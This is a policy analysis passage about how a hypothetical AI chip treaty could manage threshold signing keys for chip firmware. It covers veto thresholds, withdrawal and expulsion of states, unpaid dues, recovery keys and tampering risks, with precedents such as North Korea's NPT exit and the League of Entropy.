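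Secret control over firmware would raise p, because the other side's chips would keep enforcing the old limits while the cheater's did not. Aarne and Petrie make the same point about any hidden way around jointly set rules. A jointly signed rulebook could therefore be less stable than an agreement that only verifies what states do, because verification alone leaves the other side able to abandon the limits as soon as it detects cheating.

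States can also give orders to companies. Current chips need the manufacturer's signature on their firmware. If a chip accepted either that signature or the treaty parties' joint one, the manufacturer's home government could bypass the treaty by ordering the manufacturer to sign an update. To prevent this, the chip would have to require both signatures, or the manufacturer would have to give up its key. Requiring both would let the manufacturer, and in practice its government, block any update. No government is known to have ordered a League member to hand over its key share, so the League offers almost no evidence of how such a network would respond to government orders.

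A government could also interfere before a chip leaves the factory, by having its own public key added to the authorized ones. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and examine some of the chips under a microscope. If someone altered 1,000 chips, the chance that at least one would be in the sample is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

With 100 altered chips, it falls to about 10%. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a scheme to free a whole data centre than one involving a few machines, and stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device.

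The best protection against compulsion is to avoid depending on any one country's hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each build a security processor, and that the chip lock itself if the two processors disagree. Neither bloc could then add a secret rule on its own. This design would cost more, and either processor could stop the chip by malfunctioning. It would also need an enclosure that both blocs trusted, to protect the part that compares the processors.

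The parties could hire teams to attack the signing system before relying on it, to learn something about the risk of theft. The results would be better evidence than the League's years without a known theft, though a hired team has less time and money than a hostile state.

### Keys that chips cannot replace

When the League retired fastnet, users who needed only random numbers could change a few lines of software. A public key built into a chip's circuits can't be changed in software. Petrie would put the keys in mask ROM, memory whose contents are part of the chip's physical layout. This prevents anyone from misconfiguring the keys after manufacture, and an inspector can compare the circuit with the published design. But a mistake in a key would be in every chip made from that layout.

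Losing a licensing key could be worse than having it stolen. Petrie warns that if attackers destroyed every copy, the chips would be permanently disabled. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though these give thieves more copies to target. Anyone who stole the key could issue valid licences for as long as the chips remained in use.

Replacing the chips would take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a generation of chips remains useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one comes out. Adding new security hardware to every leading design would take one to four years more, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Changing only a hardwired key should need less design work, but the old chips would not leave service any sooner.

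Manufacturers could install a second public key in advance. Its value depends on how the chip uses the two:

- If either key is enough to approve an update, the parties can lose one and carry on, but a thief needs to steal only one.
- If the chip requires both, a thief needs both, but losing either one stops all updates.
- If the reserve key can retire the main key, but not the other way round, the parties can shut out a thief who has the main key.

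The last arrangement is the most promising, but it works only if the message that retires the main key reaches the chip. An owner working with the thief could block that message and keep installing the thief's firmware. The parties would then need inspections, or signed reports from the chips of the firmware they were running, to find the chips that had not switched.

Petrie also suggests different keys for different batches of chips. With ten batches of equal size, one stolen key would expose a tenth of the chips. But if every party kept its shares of all ten keys on the same machine, a thief who broke into enough machines would get all ten keys. Keeping the shares on separate machines would multiply the work of testing and resharing, which tired the League's operators when they had only a few networks.

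The League's experience with resharing is the part of its record most useful to a treaty. Its default network has apparently kept the same public key since July 2020 while members joined and left, which is longer than Petrie and Aarne expect a generation of chips to matter for frontier development. Treaty parties could likewise change who holds the shares without modifying any chips. Old shares would also be a risk, as they are for the League, but the risk would last longer. Former holders who pooled enough matching shares could sign updates that chips with a hardwired key would accept, until the last of those chips was switched off.

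## Thresholds, refusal and withdrawal among treaty parties

The threshold sets how many former parties would have to pool their old shares to sign an update, and how few current parties could block one. In a hypothetical example, nine states each hold one share of a key that signs firmware for AI chips. They form three blocs of three, A, B and C, whose members usually act together.

### Five signatures or seven

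With a threshold of 5, blocs A and B can sign an update without C, because together they hold six shares. With a threshold of 7, they are one share short, so every update needs a signature from each bloc. No lower threshold gives all three blocs this protection. But any three holders can then stop all signing, even if they come from different blocs.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. They argue that without one, the other parties could agree on a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one state. They write that a state needs n − k votes to block a change that requires k of n votes, but it actually needs n − k + 1. If a change requires 7 of 9 votes, withholding two still leaves the necessary seven, so a state needs three votes to block it.

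A bloc can veto signing only if all its members refuse to sign. If one state in bloc C signs with A and B, the threshold of seven signatures is met, so a government that wants to overcome C's veto has to persuade or coerce only one state. With a threshold of eight, each bloc would keep its veto after one such defection, but any two holders could then stop all signing.

The veto also makes signing less reliable. The last three columns of the table show how often signing fails if each holder is independently available 95% of the time and nobody has reissued the shares after a departure.

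| Threshold | Holders needed to block | Can two blocs sign alone? | All nine present | One has left | A bloc has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Yes | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 31 |
| 6 | 4 | Only if all six sign | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 4 |
| 7 | 3 | No | 1 in 120 | 1 in 17 | Every time |

At four updates a year, a failure rate of 1 in 120 means one failed attempt in 30 years, and the holders could try again the next day. Even a rate of 1 in 17 means one failed attempt about every four years. Ordinary breakdowns are therefore a weak argument against a threshold of 7.

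The effect is much stronger if a whole bloc leaves. The six remaining holders can neither sign nor reshare, since both require seven shares, and the key is lost unless one of the three that left comes back. Giving each state its own key wouldn't help, because the chips would accept a new list of signers only if seven of the old signers had signed it.

### When absences are political

These figures rest on the assumption that states fail like servers, which usually break down independently of one another and can be repaired. But a government can deliberately stay away for years, and its allies may do the same.

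If each bloc as a whole boycotts one signing in a hundred, independently of the other two, and the holders are otherwise as reliable as before, signing fails about once in 770 attempts at threshold 5 and once in 26 at threshold 7. The boycott rate is a guess, but even this low rate causes more failures at threshold 7 than all the technical faults together, and trying again the next day doesn't help.

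A state can also leave many arrangements through one decision. In January 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*, a single executive order withdrew the United States from 66 international organizations, agencies and commissions. Treaty parties might keep a separate key for each chip manufacturer, so that losing one key would not affect other manufacturers' chips. But a similar order could remove a state from all the signing groups on the same day.

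The League's record can't show how often treaty parties would boycott signing. Its test network lost four of twelve nodes in nine months, but because of bugs, a missed upgrade and a mistaken command, so the losses are only some evidence about neglect.

### A party withdraws and keeps its share

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from 2025, would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months because he is concerned that a state outside the agreement could obtain enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave the signatories too little time to stay ahead.

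The notice period also gives the group time to reshare a jointly held key with the departing state's help. If the parties held one ceremony a quarter, as the League plans to, a four-month notice period would include at least one. Twelve months would leave time to repeat a failed ceremony, but the departing state would keep its share until one succeeded. If all of bloc C gave a year's notice under a threshold of 7, it could block security fixes for that year or demand concessions in return for helping with the last resharing.

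North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) shows how little a notice period can guarantee. The treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 and suspended it on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, according to a United Nations account. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day (PBS NewsHour, *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty*, 2003). It argued that only one day of the 1993 notice period was left (RFE/RL).

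North Korea broke with inspections in practice even earlier. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records that North Korea began cutting the inspectors' seals and disabling their cameras on 22 December 2002. It ordered the inspectors to leave five days later.

A chip treaty could require a suspended notice period to restart from the beginning, but it could not make a state keep signing until the period ended. The group would be safer if its deadline for resharing ran from the first missed trial signature, whether or not the state had given notice. With a threshold of 5, the other states could then reshare at once. With a threshold of 7, they could replace one or two states that had stopped signing, but not a whole bloc.

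The parties might also disagree about whether a state had left. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate. Governments that took the same view of a withdrawal from a chip treaty might refuse to reshare without that state, because doing so would seem to concede that it had left. The treaty could avoid this by declaring that a change of share holders does not affect anyone's legal obligations.

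After a resharing, a departed state still has its old share, and the remaining states may have kept theirs. In an example by aragirtas on the forum of Obol, a project that splits keys among several operators, two excluded operators rebuild a key with the help of one current operator who kept an old share. In the nine-state example, a departed bloc has three old shares. At threshold 5, the key is safe from the bloc only if at least five of the six remaining states have destroyed their old shares. At threshold 7, only three need to have done so. A high threshold therefore protects better against former members, provided the group managed to reshare before they left.

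The 2025 draft treaty's notes mention a stronger deterrent. Chips would need approval from several parties to keep running, so if one state withdrew, the others could stop approving its chips. This works only if the remaining states can still approve their own. At threshold 7, the six states that remained after bloc C left could not approve any chips, so their own would shut down too. At threshold 5, they could cut off only C's chips, but they could also do so while C was still a loyal member.

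Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a licence from any one of several major states keep a chip running, so that all of them would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. That would protect C from being shut out. It would also remove the deterrent, because a major state that withdrew could license its own chips.

### A party refuses an urgent security fix

Suppose someone discovers a flaw that lets chip owners exceed an agreed limit on training. Blocs A and B want to release a patch immediately, but C won't sign it. C may suspect that the patch hides something, want a concession on another matter, or be using the flaw. Aarne and Petrie consider the last case especially worrying, since a state that had escaped the rules could withhold its signature to keep the others bound by them.

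A reluctant party could also pretend that its equipment had failed. Regular trial signatures make this excuse less believable, because a state that signed a test one day would have to explain why it couldn't sign the patch the next. Trial signatures don't help other parties determine why a state openly refuses to sign.

The League has not faced this problem, because each operator decides for itself whether to install a patch. An operator that does nothing, as cLabs did in January 2024, leaves its own node out of date but does not stop the others from updating. *Strong Federations* (2016) proposes an arrangement closer to a treaty, for blockchains run by a fixed group of operators. An outside provider writes each software update, an auditor may review it, and the provider distributes it only after a supermajority of operators has signed it. A large enough minority of operators can therefore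 block a patch, as one bloc can at a threshold of 7.

The parties could use two keys, one with a threshold of 5 for security fixes and one with a threshold of 7 for changes to the rules. But a security fix replaces program code, which also enforces the rules. Blocs A and B could remove the training limit from their own chips, or impose a new one on C's, and call the update a security fix. Petrie and Aarne's idea is instead to require more signatures for whole-system updates, which is safer but does not speed up a patch.

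A third option is to let five holders take only a limited emergency measure, such as switching off the faulty function until seven agree on a repair. Two blocs could then stop an attack without gaining the power to write new rules. They could still abuse the measure by switching off functions that C's companies needed more than their own companies did.

The holders could instead make a five-signature patch expire after 30 days unless seven holders confirmed it. A malicious patch could still do a lot of damage in 30 days, though. When a patch expired, the chip would also have to return to older code. Rollback protection blocks this, so the holders would need to sign the old code again in advance under a higher version number.

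### When the next update does not arrive

How much a refusal matters depends on what the chips do when their firmware expires. If they lock and the signing threshold is 7, any three holders can shut down every chip by refusing to sign. This threat is most useful to a state that needs the chips least, perhaps because it has a secret stock of unrestricted ones.

Aarne and Petrie would reduce this power by letting a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the life of the existing firmware. In the nine-state example, updates could require seven signatures and extensions five, with a separate key for each. One bloc could then veto a rule change but not shut down the chips. Two blocs together could still shut them down by refusing an extension, and might use that threat against the third.

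This arrangement also limits the damage if a whole bloc leaves. The six remaining states could not change the firmware, but they could keep extending it. They could also reshare the extension key among themselves, because resharing takes only five states. At a new threshold of 4 of 6, about one in 450 of their attempts to sign an extension would fail. The chips would run under the last agreed rules until the states replaced the chips, and any flaws discovered later would stay unpatched. A bloc that liked those rules, or already knew of such a flaw, might leave for that reason.

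Chips could also revert to a "baseline ruleset", a minimum that no later update could remove. Aarne and Petrie suggest it might allow small computations and the use of models already approved as safe.

| When firmware expires | Who gains bargaining power | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chips lock | Anyone who can block signing | One dispute stops every chip |
| Five holders can extend the old version | Parties that prefer the existing rules | Known flaws stay open |
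| Chips revert to a permanent minimum | Parties that mainly run finished models | Flaws in the minimum version are hard to fix |

A permanent minimum would make it easier for states to accept losing a vote, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept an indefinite halt to their frontier research. They also expect the first generation of such chips to lack this feature because it is technically difficult. They warn that nobody could patch security holes in the minimum version without the chip owners' cooperation.

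Some people might want chips to lock. Aarne and Petrie describe the argument that AI development affects all of humanity and should continue only while all major stakeholders consent. They suggest applying the veto to research chips, while chips that run finished models revert to the minimum. The parties would have to tell the two uses apart, and the minimum would have to prevent owners from doing research on the chips that run finished models.

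### A party stops paying or staffing its node

States often fall behind on their obligations without intending to leave. By 13 July 2026, only 120 of the UN's 193 members had paid that year's budget contributions in full, and 65 of those had paid a month or more late, according to JURIST's *HRW report says UN funding crisis from unpaid dues puts human rights* (2026). China paid its share months after the deadline.

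Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) reported that the United States owed the UN $4.26 billion at the end of September, including $2.95 billion for peacekeeping. Part of this debt comes from Congress's 1994 decision to cap the country's share of peacekeeping costs at 25%. The UN currently charges it 26.15%, so the debt can grow without any new decision to withhold money. Arrears can also precede withdrawal. The Nation Thailand's *What happens if the UN goes bankrupt?* (2026) notes that the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026 while still owing its contributions for 2024 and 2025.

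A signing node costs far less than a peacekeeping mission, so a treaty party is more likely to lose the people who understand its node than the money to run it. In the League of Entropy, for example, someone new to the job at KEN Labs overwrote the node's key. Shared costs, such as software maintenance and audits, are more likely to be paid late or not at all. The United States and China are together responsible for 42% of the UN's regular budget. If a chip treaty divided its costs the same way, a quarrel between its two largest payers could leave it without maintainers. The parties could limit this risk by paying for several years of shared work in advance.

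The UN can suspend the vote of a member that owes two years' contributions. The Independent's *United Nations faces 'imminent financial collapse' without urgent action, UN chief says* reports that Venezuela has lost its General Assembly vote for this reason. The Assembly can still decide without a suspended member. In a threshold network, an absent holder has the same effect as one that refuses to sign. Suspending its rights doesn't lower the number of signatures needed, so the others have to reshare the key.

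They could do this faster if they had a reserve state ready, with trained staff and tested equipment but no share. The League prepares prospective members in a similar way on its testnet. Replacing one lost holder would lower the failure rate at threshold 7 from 1 in 17 back to 1 in 120.

But the choice of replacement could change the balance of power. If bloc C lost a member and an ally of bloc A took the seat, A and B would have seven reliable votes and C would no longer have a veto. Each bloc would therefore want to name its own reserve. Leaving the seat empty could also change the balance, depending on the threshold. With eight holders, a threshold of 7 would preserve the veto of C's two remaining members, but a threshold of 6 would let A and B sign alone.

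The reserves could also hold working shares from the start. With four states in each bloc, the threshold would have to be 9 of 12 for every bloc to keep its veto. Signing would fail about once in 450 attempts, or once in 66 after one state dropped out. Losing a whole bloc would still make signing impossible, because only eight of the nine required holders would remain.

A firm deadline would stop the group from delaying the replacement. If a state missed three monthly tests, for example, the others would reshare without it. But this rule would give a state's rivals a reason to knock its node offline, so each state should have several ways to deliver its test signature, including by courier.

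The UN makes an exception for members that could not pay for reasons beyond their control, according to Inquisitr's *Trump Warned His $4 Billion Debt Puts Global Institution on the Brink*, but the General Assembly decides when it applies. In a group of nine treaty parties, the states deciding whether to grant such an exception would include rivals of the state seeking it.

### The others want to expel a party

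At threshold 5, any five states can expel any of the others by resharing without them. At threshold 7, blocs A and B cannot expel a member of C unless another member of C helps. The veto therefore protects states from expulsion as well as from unwelcome rules. It protects even a state that is plainly cheating, if that state has loyal allies.

Any seven states that agreed could do much more than expel one member, because drand's form of resharing can replace every holder and change the threshold. A, B and one defector from C could expel C's other two members and lower the threshold so that they no longer needed the defector. With a group key, the public key would stay the same and the chips could not detect the change. If each party had its own key, the chips would need an update that everyone could read, with a new list of signers or a new required number of them. States that fear expulsion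 therefore have good reason to prefer separate keys.

The League has announced no expulsions. The closest parallel is its vote to cut the fastnet network from 21 nodes to 14, which Randamu described as a way to save work on a network that was closing anyway. The League's software has also had trouble removing members who were willing to leave. In the February 2024 bug that McClurg described, the coordinator's node required new signatures even from the departing members. An expelled state would refuse to supply one, so a treaty's software must not need anything from it. The other states would also need a way to replace a coordinator that was allied with the expelled state and kept aborting the ceremony.

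Expulsion might also defeat its own purpose. The expelled state would still have chips that accepted the group's updates, but no say in what those updates contained, so it would have more reason to tamper with the chips or make unrestricted ones.

Milder penalties can have a similar result. On 10 June 1994 the IAEA's board suspended most of its technical assistance to North Korea, which left the agency three days later. The IAEA said the country's inspection agreement was still binding, but North Korea claimed it no longer had to let inspectors work. The dispute was already more than a year old, so the penalty may not have caused the departure. The case is still a reason to give a penalized state a clear way back, for example by promising to reissue its share once it passes an inspection.

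### Who could use a recovery key

The parties could put a second public key in every chip in case they lost the ability to sign with the first. Backups are common in other systems. Lit Protocol's *Distributed Key Generation* describes a network that regularly backs up the root keys from which it derives its other keys. Signing in that network takes more than two-thirds of the nodes, which would be seven of nine. A backup is useful if fires, broken disks or careless staff destroy too many shares.

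A recovery key is harder to design for the departure of a bloc. If blocs A and B can use the key without bloc C, they can also do so while C is still a member, so C no longer has a veto. If they need C's help, the key is useless once C has left. The cryptography provides no way to tell whether C left or the other blocs excluded it.

Outside trustees could make that judgement. Seven institutions in neutral countries might hold shares of the recovery key, with any five able to use it, the same threshold that protects the backups of the DNS root key. The trustees could then reprogram the chips of every major state, and spies would have a second set of shares to steal. To limit the trustees' power, the chips could accept only one kind of message from them, an order to replace the group public key.

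The chips could also wait 90 days before carrying out the order and cancel it if any bloc sent a signed objection. If C had left and stayed silent, the other six states would get a working key again. If C was still a member, it could protect its veto by objecting.

However, C could leave and keep objecting just to do damage. If the treaty limited the number of objections, A and B could wait until C had used them up, which would turn its veto into a delay. An objection also has to reach the chips, and A and B control the data centres on their territory and could keep it out. Inspectors might discover later that the chips had accepted a new key, but by then C would have lost its say over them.

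Letting five holders extend the old firmware is a safer fallback for most disputes, because it keeps the chips running without giving anyone a new way to change the rules. But the six remaining states cannot repair a serious flaw in chips they may depend on for years. They would have to weigh the risk of leaving such a flaw unfixed against the risk of someone misusing a recovery key.
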